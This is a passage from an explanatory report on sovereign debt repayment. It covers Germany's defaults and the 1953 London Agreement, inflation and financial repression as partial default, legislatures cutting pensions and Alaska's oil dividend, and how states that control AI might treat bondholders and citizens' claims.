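Germany's defaults in the 1930s are one of the clearest cases supporting the sanctions theory of repayment. Germany owed similar debts to investors from several countries at the same time, and it paid more to those whose governments could intercept its export earnings. Threatening to intercept them was enough, as the bargaining model predicts.

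### The London Agreement of 1953

After the Second World War, the occupying powers wanted West Germany to accept the old debts before they gave it more control over its own affairs. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer accepted them in March 1951. Two years later West Germany and its creditors signed the London Agreement, which covered about 30 billion marks. Roughly half was pre-war debt, and the rest was mostly owed for American aid since 1945.

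The 1953 London Debt Agreement cut the German debts it covered by about half. Bondholders generally kept their principal but accepted lower interest and later repayment. The United States reduced its claim for post-war aid from $3.2 billion to $1.2 billion, which left West Germany better able to pay private creditors. The agreement also barred discrimination between creditors of different nationalities, so Germany could no longer favour those whose countries could put the most pressure on its trade.

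West Germany could afford these terms. Its first annual payments were about 3 per cent of its exports, and in return it regained its credit and moved closer to full sovereignty. The agreement also postponed governments' claims for reparations until a final peace settlement. Some unpaid interest from 1945 to 1952 would fall due only if Germany reunified. Germany issued bonds for this interest after 1990 and made the last payment in October 2010.

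Bondholders still had to prove that their bonds were genuine claims, because Germany had not cancelled many of the bonds it repurchased in the 1930s, and Soviet troops had taken large numbers of them from Berlin in 1945. According to Eichengreen and Portes, most of the defaulted bonds passed this check only in 1955, more than twenty years after Germany had stopped paying.

### What bondholders earned

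Eichengreen and Portes followed 50 dollar bonds and 31 sterling bonds from the 1920s, some for more than half a century, to find out how investors fared in the end. They calculated each bond's internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which all the payments an investor received are together worth the purchase price. An investor who paid $95 for a bond and received $6 a year for five years, nothing for the next fifteen, and then $100 would have earned about 2 per cent a year.

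| Investment | Return per year |
|---|---|
| 31 overseas government bonds in sterling | 5.41% |
| British government perpetual bonds | 4.48% |
| 33 foreign government bonds in dollars | 3.25% |
| All 50 foreign bonds in dollars, including companies | 0.72% |
| High-grade American city bonds | 4.11% |

British investors did better because default lowered the return on sterling bonds by less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 11 on government dollar bonds. Among bonds that never defaulted, dollar bonds returned slightly more than sterling bonds, at 6.7 per cent a year against 5.8 per cent.

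In their 1989 paper, Eichengreen and Portes judged lending to governments more favourably, concluding that sovereign loans returned more on average than British and American government bonds yielded. The earlier dollar sample was small, and a few large failures strongly affected its results. They also had to guess how many investors had accepted each settlement, and some Americans probably sold their bonds back to the defaulting government at very low prices that nobody recorded.

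Germany's dollar bonds had the worst average return in the sample, about −14 per cent a year. Eichengreen and Portes suggest that the threat of trade sanctions may explain why British investors did so much better on Germany's sterling bonds. But all the sterling bonds came from governments or cities, whereas Americans had also lent to German companies and banks. The gap disappears among public borrowers. Dollar bonds of Berlin and Hanover returned 3.0 and 4.5 per cent, while sterling bonds of Cologne and Munich returned 2.4 and 1.8 per cent. Sanctions clearly won some creditors better treatment in the 1930s, but these few bonds do not show that the advantage lasted after 1953.

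### Whether the countries that paid gained from it

Argentina's national government paid throughout, and its bond in the sample returned 6.6 per cent a year, compared with 3.9 per cent for Colombia's and 2.5 per cent for Chile's. Erika Jorgensen and Jeffrey Sachs compared Argentina with four defaulters, Bolivia, Chile, Colombia and Peru, in *Default and Renegotiation of Latin American Foreign Bonds in the Interwar Period* (1988). The defaulters eventually obtained large reductions in their debts. Argentina paid in full but found it no easier to borrow after the war.

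Eichengreen and Portes reached the same conclusion for a wider group of countries. Once defaulters had settled, they had almost the same access to foreign loans as countries that had never missed a payment. Defaulters also seem to have recovered faster from the Depression, but it is hard to credit default alone, because they often increased public spending and loosened monetary policy at the same time.

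These findings count against a simple version of the reputation theory, in which lenders reward every country that pays. But they are a poor test of whether lenders remember defaults. Hardly any country could sell bonds abroad in the first decades after the war, so lenders had little chance to treat Argentina better than Chile. The defaulters also had to settle before they could borrow, and many had defaulted during a disaster that lenders could see was not entirely their fault.

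### Why bondholders recovered more than governments

By 1934 the United States had received about $2.7 billion on its war loans, roughly a quarter of what it had lent, excluding the interest it was owed. Graf von Luckner and colleagues estimate the average loss to private lenders over two centuries at about 45 per cent. Foreign government bonds of the 1920s gave investors a positive return on average, although holders of some bonds lost nearly everything.

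Differences in ability to pay cannot explain this, because Britain and France were much richer than most of the countries that defaulted on private bonds. Australia and New Zealand owed both kinds of debt. They suspended war debt payments to the British government in 1932, with little objection from Britain, but kept paying British bondholders.

Bondholders wanted only repayment and could wait decades for it. A government that wanted to sell new bonds usually had to settle with them first. Besides repayment, the American government wanted export markets, stable European banks and, later, allies against Germany. Pressing hard for the war debts would have endangered these other aims. In the 1953 London agreement on German debts, the United States gave up much of its own claim and helped private creditors recover theirs.

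The war debts were also unusually hard to collect because they came from a common war effort, to which the debtors believed they had already contributed their share in lives. The American government seems to have learned from this. Under Lend-Lease it did not charge its allies for supplies they used up in the Second World War, and in 1945 it asked Britain to pay only $650 million, mostly for goods left over or still on their way.

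## Inflation and financial repression as partial default

Britain never resumed payment on its war debt to the United States, but it paid all the interest due on its own bonds. After the Second World War it owed more than twice its national income, mostly to its own residents and in pounds. Many bondholders got back less in real terms than they had lent, because prices rose faster than their interest accumulated.

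### What a fixed payment will buy

What a bond's fixed payment is worth in today's prices depends on inflation:

Real value = F ÷ (1 + π)^t

F is the payment, π is the yearly inflation rate, and t is the number of years until the payment arrives.

Suppose an investor buys a ten-year government bond for $1,000, receives $40 a year in interest, and gets the $1,000 back at the end. If inflation is 2 per cent a year, the final $1,000 will buy what $820 buys today, and the ten interest payments add $359, for a total of about $1,180 in today's money. If inflation is 8 per cent, the principal is worth $463 and the interest $268, for a total of about $730. In the second case, the government has paid every dollar on time, but its payments have 27 per cent less purchasing power than the money it borrowed.

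In a free market, only unexpected inflation takes wealth from lenders. An investor who foresees 8 per cent inflation will demand about 10 per cent interest, which leaves her as well off as 4 per cent interest does when inflation is 2 per cent. Lenders gain when inflation is lower than they expected, as it was in the Depression.

Short maturities limit creditors' losses from inflation. If inflation jumps from 2 to 8 per cent, the holder of a one-year note loses less than 6 per cent of its buying power before she can demand a higher rate on the next one, while the holder of the ten-year bond loses 38 per cent. Inflation does not reduce the real value of bonds whose payments rise with prices, and gold clauses once offered similar protection. Fukunaga, Komatsuzaki and Matsuoka (2019), in *Inflation and Public Debt Reversals in Advanced Economies*, estimate that an inflation shock of 1 percentage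 point lowers public debt by only about 0.5 to 1 per cent of national income.

### How financial repression traps savers

Financial repression means rules that make savers hold government debt at returns below the market rate, often below inflation. It lets a government gain even from inflation that everyone expects, because savers cannot demand more interest or easily move their money.

One tool of financial repression is a ceiling on interest rates. During the Second World War the US Treasury set rates from 0.375 per cent on three-month bills to 2.5 per cent on the longest bonds. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, held rates down by buying bonds whenever their prices were about to fall, and was obliged to do so until March 1951. Another rule, Regulation Q, barred banks from paying interest on current accounts and capped interest on savings accounts. Savers could therefore expect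 little better from a bank than from government bonds.

Governments can also require banks, insurers and pension funds to hold government bonds, and modern rules often do this indirectly. International banking standards let banks treat their own government's bonds as risk-free, so banks need no capital to cover possible losses on them. The bonds also count towards the liquid assets that banks must keep in case depositors withdraw their money. These rules may make banks safer, so it is hard to tell whether a government adopted them to protect depositors or to borrow cheaply.

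Capital controls stop savers from sending their money to countries where it would earn more. Governments sometimes restrict other ways of protecting savings too. The United States, for example, banned most private gold holdings from 1933 until the end of 1974.

Central banks can hold down interest rates by buying government bonds. They pay with reserves, which are deposits that commercial banks keep at the central bank. If the central bank pays a market rate on these reserves, the state has only swapped long-term debt for debt whose interest rate can change overnight. If it pays less, commercial banks and their customers bear the cost.

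In 1951 the Treasury persuaded investors to exchange marketable bonds for 29-year bonds they could not sell, offering an extra quarter of a percentage point of interest. William McChesney Martin, the Treasury official in charge, admitted to the Federal Reserve that the exchange was "an attempt to lock up as much as possible" of the long-term debt.

### How governments shrank their debts after 1945

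Reinhart and Sbrancia (2014), in *The Liquidation of Government Debt*, measured the effect of these policies in twelve countries, mostly from 1945 to 1980. For each year they averaged the interest rates on all of a government's debts, weighted by size, and adjusted the result for consumer price inflation. If this real rate was negative, they called the year a "liquidation year". They then calculated how much debt the government had shed:

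Liquidation = size of the negative real rate × domestic debt

Suppose a government owes 100 per cent of national income at an average interest rate of 2 per cent, and prices rise by 6 per cent. The real interest rate is about −3.8 per cent, so in one year the real value of the government's debt falls by about 3.8 per cent of national income without it raising any tax.

| Country | Share of years with a negative real rate | Average real rate | Debt liquidated in such a year, as share of national income |
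|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | −0.3% | 1.9% |
| Britain | 67% | −1.7% | 3.3% |
| Australia | 44% | −1.2% | 2.4% |
| France | 65% | −6.6% | 6.1% |
| Argentina | 94% | −21.5% | 3.1% |

Argentina imposed much larger losses on its bondholders than Britain did but gained about as much, because savers abandoned its domestic debt and left less for inflation to erode. By the early 1980s it owed more than half of its debt abroad. It could not inflate away debt owed in foreign currency, and it defaulted in 1982.

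After the Napoleonic Wars, when Britain had stable prices and open capital markets, it took more than 40 years to reduce its debt from 260 to about 100 per cent of national income. After the Second World War it achieved a similar reduction in 20 years, although the economy grew at about the same rate in both periods.

Surprise inflation explains only part of these losses. Reinhart and Sbrancia estimated what inflation people expected each year and found that actual inflation was far higher in only about 15 to 28 per cent of the liquidation years. In most of the others, savers could probably see that they were losing money but had few ways to avoid it. Surprises mattered more in the 1970s, however, and estimates of what people expected decades ago are rough.

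Estimating the interest rates governments would have paid in a free market is even harder. Reinhart and Sbrancia tried real rates of 1, 2 and 3 per cent for every country and year. *The Coming Great Repression?* (Bolhuis, Koosakul and colleagues, 2026) instead compared banks, which regulators could push into buying government bonds, with households, which they could not. If banks held unusually large amounts of bonds despite poor returns, the paper attributed the excess to repression. It then calculated how far interest rates would have had to rise for investors to hold the same bonds willingly.

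By this method, repression lowered Britain's debt by 91 per cent of national income between 1945 and 1955. The debt fell by only about 75 points in total because other factors pushed it up. The estimate for repression drops to 61 points if the market interest rate is assumed to be 2 per cent after inflation, as in one of Reinhart and Sbrancia's scenarios. For the United States, Bolhuis and colleagues attribute 18 points of debt reduction to repression, 15 to surprise inflation and 21 to budget surpluses before interest, while the debt fell by 46 points overall. The results depend on an assumption about how readily investors switch between assets, so the British figure in particular is only approximate.

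The American figures also cast doubt on a stronger claim in Rogoff's *America's Coming Crash* (2025) that the debt would probably have grown relative to the economy without repression. If repression accounts for 18 of the 46 points, the ratio would still have fallen without it, though more slowly. Fast growth also helped lower the ratio. The Peterson Foundation's *Deficits and Debt in the Lens of History* puts American growth at 4.2 per cent a year in the 1950s and 4.5 per cent in the 1960s.

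### Germany in 1923

Germany's government went much further. It had paid for most of the First World War by borrowing, and afterwards covered its deficits by creating money. A dollar cost 4.2 marks in 1914 and 4.2 trillion in November 1923. That month the government introduced a new currency, with each new mark replacing a trillion old ones. The war debt of about 154 billion old marks was then worth 15 pfennigs, or 0.15 new marks.

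Hyperinflation did not reduce reparations, which Germany owed in gold. It also reduced the real value of tax revenue, because prices rose between the day people incurred a tax and the day they paid it. *Inflation and public finances* calculates that if prices rise by 20 per cent a month and companies pay a sales tax 60 days late, the tax loses 31 per cent of its value before the government receives it. In the autumn of 1923 German prices were doubling every few days.

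German creditors got a little back. In November 1923 the country's highest court ruled that a borrower could not pay off a mortgage in worthless marks, because this violated the duty of good faith. Laws passed in 1925 restored 25 per cent of the original value of most mortgages. Holders of government bonds generally got 2.5 per cent, or up to 12.5 per cent if they had owned the bonds since before the worst of the inflation. The state therefore imposed a much larger loss on its own lenders than it let private borrowers impose on theirs.

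### The inflation after 2021

Prices rose much faster than investors expected in 2021 and 2022, after governments had spent years selling long-term bonds at very low interest rates. Nair and Sturzenegger (2024), in *Great Dilution*, estimate that this unexpected inflation gained the US Treasury 6 per cent of national income, or roughly $1.5 trillion, and that a third of that came from foreign creditors. The gain could reach 20 per cent if inflation took long enough to return to its 2 per cent target. Other governments that had borrowed in dollars at fixed rates also gained.

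As a share of the economy, 6 per cent is about half of what the US government saved by not honouring its gold clauses. Bondholders challenged that decision in the Supreme Court, but holders of ordinary Treasuries had no legal grounds to sue in 2022.

The IMF reported that global public debt fell faster in 2021 and 2022 than at any time in 70 years, to 92 per cent of world income, though it was still about 8 points higher than in 2019. Inflation and the economic recovery after the pandemic both contributed, so the fall does not measure the losses from inflation alone. Darvas (2022) tried to isolate the effect of inflation by comparing forecasts from before and after the surge. Unexpected inflation lowered the forecast debt ratio for 2026 in 14 of 16 countries, assuming that nothing else changed in response.

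The gain was also partly temporary, because governments have to replace maturing bonds with new ones at current interest rates. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The $39 trillion national debt just got its own version*, reports that American net interest payments passed $1 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year, compared with $345 billion in 2020. Higher rates explain part of the increase and new borrowing much of the rest.

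### Whether inflation is a default

Rogoff calls unexpectedly high inflation "a form of partial default" because investors get back dollars that buy less. Reinhart and Sbrancia described financial repression as a "subtle type of debt restructuring" in the 2011 version of their study. On this view, an investor who loses 30 per cent of her wealth to inflation is no better off than one who loses 30 per cent in an exchange of bonds. If only the exchange counts as default, governments that borrow in their own currency will look safer than they are.

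The argument against treating inflation as default is that the government still pays what the contract requires. An ordinary Treasury bond promises a fixed number of dollars, with no guarantee of what they will buy. Buyers know this, and the interest rate includes some compensation for the risk. Those who want protection can usually buy inflation-linked bonds instead. Calling every inflation surprise a default would also have odd results. An oil shock could put a careful government in default, and a government would be overpaying its creditors whenever prices rose less than expected.

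The contract view defines default better, because a government that pays in full and leaves the terms alone has kept its promise. But it is a poor guide to risk, because a pension fund whose members will need food and heating in twenty years has to know what its bonds will buy then, whether or not a loss of purchasing power counts as default. Deliberate financial repression also weakens the argument that investors accepted the risk, since a bank or pension fund legally required to hold government bonds has not freely agreed to their terms.

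### Why strong states prefer this route

Inflation can erode only debts owed in a state's own currency, and strong states can usually borrow in their own currency for long periods at low interest.

Creditors have almost no remedy against inflation and financial repression. A bondholder who receives every promised dollar cannot sue for breach of contract, so sovereign immunity never becomes an issue. She cannot hold out for better terms either, because the government makes no offer for her to refuse. The loss builds up over years through decisions about interest rates, bank rules and bond purchases, each of which may have another justification. No missed payment or act of parliament marks a date of default. Reinhart and Sbrancia add that most voters do not notice this kind of tax.

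Voters notice rising prices, and many of them own bonds through their pension funds. Governments can reduce opposition to inflation by raising pensions and benefits in line with prices, as the IMF finds nearly all advanced economies do for pensions. This offsets some of what inflation saves them on their debt.

### Prospects for repression in 2026

*Trump just soft-launched higher inflation as the new solution* (Pringle, 2026) reports that President Trump told *Time* that "certain levels of inflation will also pay off that debt very rapidly". The American debt had reached $40 trillion, or more than 120 per cent of national income. If the estimate by Fukunaga and colleagues holds for large shocks, reducing it to 100 per cent would take 20 to 40 percentage points of unexpected inflation. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, has said he will not tolerate inflation above the 2 per cent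 target, and the Fed recently raised interest rates. But Congress granted the Fed its independence and could let the Treasury set rates in an emergency.

Milder repression may already have begun. In *The Treasury's recent moves in the bond and currency markets*, Ma (2026) quotes an economist who calls those moves "soft-form financial repression". Bolhuis and colleagues estimate that repression saved the median advanced economy 0.08 per cent of national income in 2008 and 0.51 per cent in 2020, the last year in their data. In *From Fiscal Deadlock to Financial Repression* (Jeanne, 2025), repression typically begins once debt passes 100 to 120 per cent of national income. Jeanne thinks the United States could go considerably further before it needed the most damaging measures. A 2025 law also created a new group of captive buyers by requiring issuers of dollar stablecoins (digital tokens worth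 one dollar each) to back them with Treasuries or insured bank deposits.

Repression would probably save the government less than it did after 1945, because savers can now move money abroad or into many other assets. Foreigners hold close to a third of the American debt, and Rogoff expects them to try to sell if the government uses repression on a large scale. He thinks it would be hard to stop them without an outright default.

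## Benefits a legislature can take back

State pensions usually rise with prices, so inflation harms pensioners less than bondholders. A change in the law is a bigger danger to pensioners, but some benefits with almost no legal protection have survived for generations.

### Why Social Security is not a debt

Social Security, the American state pension, is an entitlement. The government must pay everyone who meets the conditions in the Social Security Act, but only as long as Congress leaves those conditions in place. Workers and their employers each pay a tax of 6.2 per cent on wages up to a yearly limit. Most of the tax goes straight to people who have already retired, and a worker's own pension depends on past earnings, not on the tax paid. Workers are therefore not lending the government money, although paying the tax resembles saving or buying insurance.

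The leading case on what workers are owed is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). Ephram Nestor moved from Bulgaria to the United States in 1913. He and his employers paid the Social Security tax from 1936 to 1955, when he qualified for a pension of $55.60 a month. In July 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939, when membership was legal. Under a law Congress passed in 1954, deportation on this ground also ended his pension.

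A lower court ruled that Congress had taken an "accrued property right" from Nestor, but the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that Nestor's claim was unlike an annuity, whose holder buys an income with premiums. Social Security relied on forecasts that were bound to be partly wrong, so Congress needed room to adjust it. Congress had also reserved the right to "alter, amend, or repeal any provision" when it first passed the Act.

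The one limit Harlan left is the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which still protects workers from a cut that is "patently arbitrary" and has no rational justification. Congress can easily meet this test. Harlan accepted, for example, that Congress could stop paying deportees because they would not spend the money in the United States, and he thought it irrelevant whether this had actually been Congress's reason.

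Four justices on the U.S. Supreme Court dissented. Hugo Black accepted that Congress could close the programme to new workers, but argued that it could not cut off people who had already paid. He wrote that people who pay insurance premiums think they are buying insurance, not "flexibility and boldness", the qualities Harlan had said the programme needed. The dissenters also thought Congress was punishing Nestor without a trial.

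Courts have since allowed cuts with very little notice. A rise in federal employees' pensions took effect on 1 December 1985, for payment in January, and Congress suspended it on 12 December. Retirees argued that the rise was already their property but lost. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Reform*, Congress probably could not bind itself even by passing a law that guaranteed benefits. Courts would be unlikely to treat a one-sided promise as a contract, and one Congress generally cannot stop the next from changing a law.

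### When a benefit is also a contract

Black relied on *Lynch v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided unanimously in 1934. During the First World War, the government sold life and disability insurance to soldiers. It charged them peacetime premiums, required no medical examination and bore the extra cost of war deaths itself. In March 1933, short of revenue, Congress repealed "all laws granting or pertaining to" one type of policy, along with many veterans' pensions. The beneficiaries of two dead veterans sued.

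Justice Louis Brandeis distinguished the pensions from the insurance policies. Congress could withdraw the pensions whenever it liked because they were gratuities, or gifts. The policies were contracts, and contracts are property under the Fifth Amendment. Brandeis called cancelling a contract to reduce spending "an act of repudiation", which the government's need to save money did not justify.

Brandeis added that Congress could withdraw the government's consent to be sued at any time, which would leave policyholders with a valid contract and no court to enforce it. The policyholders won only because Congress had tried to cancel the policies rather than just withdraw that consent. A year later, in *Perry v. United States*, the Court again recognised a right against the government but awarded the creditor no money.

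American states could once cut their own employees' pensions as easily as Congress can cut Social Security. In *Dodge v. Board of Education* (1937), a retired Chicago schoolteacher challenged an Illinois law that had cut her pension from $1,500 a year to $500. The earlier law had promised the full amount "annually and for life", but the Supreme Court upheld the cut because it presumed that such laws set policy rather than create a contract.

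Since 1970, the Illinois constitution has made membership of a public pension scheme an enforceable contract and forbidden the state to reduce the benefits. In 2013 the legislature passed a law to save money by reducing yearly pension increases and raising retirement ages. The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down in 2015, although the pension funds were about $100 billion short. The judges held that a financial emergency did not entitle the state to ignore its constitution.

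Even this kind of clause does not always protect pensions. Michigan's constitution also protects public pensions, but when Detroit went bankrupt in 2013, a judge ruled that federal bankruptcy law overrode that protection. Most of the city's retired civilian workers took a cut of 4.5 per cent and lost their yearly increases. The state of Illinois cannot cut its pensions this way, because American states cannot file for bankruptcy. But voters can amend a state constitution, as Arizona voters did in 2016 to allow smaller pension increases for retired police officers and firefighters.

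### How legislatures have cut pensions in practice

Congress has used its power over Social Security cautiously. By early 1983, the retirement fund was months away from being unable to pay full benefits on time. Members of both parties agreed on a package of tax rises and benefit cuts. ElderLawAnswers' *What the New Social Security Trust Fund Report Means for You* (2026) notes that the package kept full payments going for decades.

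The largest benefit cut was an increase in the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, which lowers the monthly pension of someone who retires at 65 by about 13 per cent. Congress phased in the increase so slowly that it did not affect anyone then over 45 and applied in full only to people then 23 or younger. People who had already retired waited six months longer for their next inflation increase, and those with higher incomes began to pay tax on up to half of their benefits. Congress did not link the income thresholds for this tax to inflation, so the tax has reached more pensioners over time without another vote.

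Latvia cut benefits much faster. In 2009 its economy was shrinking by more than a tenth, and the government depended on emergency loans from the IMF and the European Union. From July it reduced state pensions by 10 per cent, and by 70 per cent for pensioners who still had jobs. In December the Constitutional Court ruled that this violated the right to social security in Latvia's constitution. The court found that the government had not properly considered gentler options, and did not accept its promises to foreign lenders as an excuse. The government had to restore the pensions and repay what it had withheld.

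A court did more than voters to secure Latvian pensioners' money. Voters re-elected the prime minister in 2010, after the court's ruling. In the United States, the courts offered almost no protection, but Congress spared nearly everyone close to retirement when it cut benefits.

### What happens when the trust fund runs out

Pensions may soon fall far more abruptly if Congress does nothing. Social Security's retirement fund consists of past surpluses, which it has lent to the Treasury. The fund paid out $200 billion more than it took in during 2025 and ended the year with $2.3 trillion. The Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) projects that the fund will run out in the last quarter of 2032. Its income would then cover 78 per cent of benefits, and 62 per cent by 2100.

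The Social Security Act would still entitle people to full benefits, but the Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to spend money they do not have. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2020) finds it unclear what the Social Security Administration would do. The agency might send smaller payments on time or full payments late.

A retiree entitled to $2,000 a month would receive $1,560 at 78 per cent, and after ten years the government would owe her $52,800. She would keep her legal right to this money, but on the trustees' projections the fund would never have enough to pay it. Her position would resemble that of a bondholder during an indefinite moratorium, except that Congress could also cancel the arrears by amending the Act.

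Congress still has time to prevent a sudden 22 per cent cut by raising taxes, borrowing or reducing benefits more gradually. Few members would want to defend such a cut to the more than 62 million people who receive retirement or survivors' benefits, but Congress's record in 1983 suggests that it will act late.

### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska's yearly payment to its residents is the closest precedent for a promised share of public wealth. In 1976, as oil money began to arrive, voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund. The fund receives at least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from minerals, and its principal can only be invested, not spent. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a dividend from the fund's earnings. Supporters hoped the dividend would give Alaskans a reason to defend the fund.

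State law sets out a formula for the dividend:

Dividend = 50% × 21% × (fund's net income over the last five years) ÷ number of eligible residents

If the fund earned $24 billion over five years and 630,000 people qualified, each would receive $4,000.

The legislature followed the formula for more than three decades. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, it approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half. Each resident received $1,022, compared with $2,072 the year before. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker said the cut was necessary to ensure future dividends.

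Senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. The constitution sends the fund's income to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". They argued that the dividend formula was such a law, so the money should go to residents automatically, without a yearly appropriation that a governor could veto.

In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the legislature must approve the Permanent Fund dividend every year and that the governor can reduce it. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose, because its drafters wanted each legislature and governor to control spending. The 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but the court found none for income coming out of it. The state cannot spend the principal without another constitutional amendment, but residents have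 no constitutional right to the earnings.

The formula for Alaska's dividend is still law, but legislators no longer follow it. In 2018 they began using the Permanent Fund's earnings for other public spending. The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* shows dividends of between $992 and $1,702 in every year from 2016 to 2024 except 2022, when oil prices were high and residents got $3,284. The 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The formula would have paid about $3,800, according to Bohrer's *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund* (2025).

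Alaskans received $1,200 in 2026, including $200 to help with energy costs. Keithley, who campaigns for full dividends, calculates in *The Friday column* (2026) that the dividend formula would have paid roughly $3,900. By his figure, Alaskans lost 69 per cent of that amount, a larger share than foreign creditors lose in the average debt restructuring.

Alaska's fund held $83 billion in 2025, but the state could not spend most of it. Bohrer reports that lawmakers widely consider the dividend formula unaffordable and that in 2025 they weighed the dividend against money for schools. Yet Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, so it could have raised more money through taxes. Keithley argues that cutting the dividend is itself a tax that takes a larger share of income from poor families than from rich ones. A sales tax would also collect money from tourists and seasonal workers.

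### What protects a promised benefit

Voters protect benefits less reliably than the survival of Social Security suggests. Almost every Alaskan household gets the state's Permanent Fund dividend, and in 2018 Alaskans elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to pay it in full. In 2025 he proposed about $3,900 per person, but the legislature approved $1,000. The governor can reduce the amount the legislature approves but cannot increase it.

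Social Security is also better protected than Alaska's dividend when politicians cannot agree. Its payments continue without a yearly vote, so opponents of a cut need only block a new law. Alaskans get nothing unless the legislature approves a dividend, so supporters have to win every year. Social Security will lose this advantage when its fund runs out, because deadlock will then produce a cut. Voters also do little to protect the benefits of groups with few votes or allies, such as deported Communists.

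Nestor had paid contributions for 19 years, but they did not give him a legal right to his pension. Contributions may still make a benefit politically harder to cut. Walter George, a senator who helped to write the Social Security Act, called the pension "an earned right" rather than charity, and many Americans see it that way. Alaskans paid nothing towards their dividend, which may have made it easier to cut. But the two programmes differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show how much contributions matter.

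Constitutional text protected pensioners in Illinois and Latvia better than votes or contributions had protected Alaskans. Alaska's constitution does protect the pensions that state employees have already earned and the principal of the Permanent Fund, but not the fund's dividend. A legislature that has to pay one group in full also has less money for everyone else.

A government could instead give people assets of their own. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals for sharing the wealth from advanced AI by how much control they give citizens. A basic income gives the least, a state wealth fund somewhat more, and privately owned shares more still, because shareholders can vote and collect dividends without going through the state. Trammell and Ho also point out that rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour earns little,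 so payments can last even when the recipients own nothing.

Owning shares would have protected Alaskans from the 2016 veto, since the governor could not have cancelled a company's dividend by reducing a line in the budget. The state would have had to pay compensation to seize the shares. But it could still have taxed the income heavily, and governments sometimes force owners to sell cheaply, as the federal government did with gold in 1933. Owners can also sell their shares in a bad year and lose the future income, which is why some proposals would restrict sales.

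## What the record predicts for claims on states that control AI

Alaskans who lose part of their dividend can usually fall back on wages. If AI systems and robots could do every job, many people might have no income except a state dividend or the returns on bonds and shares. No state has yet governed under those conditions. The historical record comes from governments that still needed lenders, soldiers and workers, so predictions about how a state that needs them less would treat its creditors rest on analogy or economic theory.

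### The claims and who holds them

Foreigners held $9.24 trillion of US government bonds in September 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China Cuts US Treasury Holdings in September to Lowest Level* (2026). Britain held $986 billion, and China held $564 billion, its lowest since 2008. Japan, the largest holder, had $1.1 trillion in June, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Major Foreign Holders of Treasury Securities*.

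Foreign governments also own stakes in AI companies. Singapore's and Qatar's state funds bought shares in the American developer Anthropic in 2025. Trammell and Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that an ordinary American could not buy shares in Elon Musk's xAI through a pension account, but the sultan of Oman could. Such a stake is a claim on a company, not on a state, but the company's home government can tax the profits or seize the shares.

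Citizen dividends and basic incomes funded by AI are mostly proposals so far. Trammell and Ho list Musk, the investor Vinod Khosla and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton among supporters of a basic income. A small American scheme already gives people assets instead. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028.

Promises between governments to share income from AI are still hypothetical, but poor countries may come to need them. These countries have been catching up with rich ones by importing machines that make their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that this will stop once machines no longer need workers. Each country's income would then depend mainly on how much capital it started with. Trammell and Patel consider redistribution between countries even more utopian than a global tax on capital.

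### Why a debt shrinks while a share of profits grows

At present, machines need people to run them. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so adding capital lowers its return and raises wages. Trammell and Patel think this is why capital owners have received only 20 to 40 per cent of income in rich countries. If robots could do all the work, they would stay useful however many there were, and the owners' share would rise towards 100 per cent.

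Very fast growth would affect a fixed debt and a share of profits in opposite ways. Suppose a country with no inflation has an income of 100 and a debt of 120 at 4 per cent interest. It pays the interest every year and replaces maturing bonds at the same rate. It has also promised foreigners a tenth of its AI profits. Those profits start at 10 per cent of national income and stay there with ordinary growth, but rise to 60 per cent with very fast growth.

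| | Today | After 10 years at 2% growth | After 10 years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 122 | 1,379 |
| Debt, as share of income | 120% | 98% | 9% |
| Yearly interest | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Interest, as share of income | 4.8% | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| Yearly payment from AI profits | 1 | 1.2 | 83 |
| That payment, as share of income | 1% | 1% | 6% |

Suppose that refusing either claim would cost the state 5 per cent of its income each year in lost trade and investment. Today it would honour both. After ten years of very fast growth, it would still pay the bondholders, because refusing would save only 0.3 per cent of its income, but it would gain by keeping the AI profits. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and AI might change the real penalty, but the contrast between the two claims follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on historical analogy.

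A basic income that costs 10 per cent of national income today, and stays fixed in purchasing power, would take only 0.7 per cent after ten years of 30 per cent annual growth. The government could easily afford it, but the recipients would have fallen far behind everyone who owned capital. A dividend set as a share of profits would keep up with the economy, but it would give the legislature a growing reason to cut it.

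Fast growth makes a debt cheap only if its interest rate stays low. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5 per cent in a fully automated economy. If the country in the example had to replace all its bonds at 30 per cent, its yearly interest would rise from 4.8 to 36. Interest payments in the United States would increase soon after such a rise in rates, because so much of its debt matures every few months. The government would then have a strong reason to hold interest rates down by regulation, as many governments did after 1945.

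Holders of older bonds would do badly even if the government kept every promise. If market rates jumped from 4 to 30 per cent, a $100 ten-year bond just issued at 4 per cent would fall in value to about $20. Its owner would still receive every payment, and the money would buy as much as before, but the owner would have missed most of the gains from the boom.

### Whether the state would still need lenders and suppliers

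The reputation theory predicts that a state will stop repaying once it will never need to borrow again. AI could have the same effect as the oil discovery in Eaton and Gersovitz's model, by giving a government enough revenue in good years and bad. Lenders who expected this might stop lending well before it happened.

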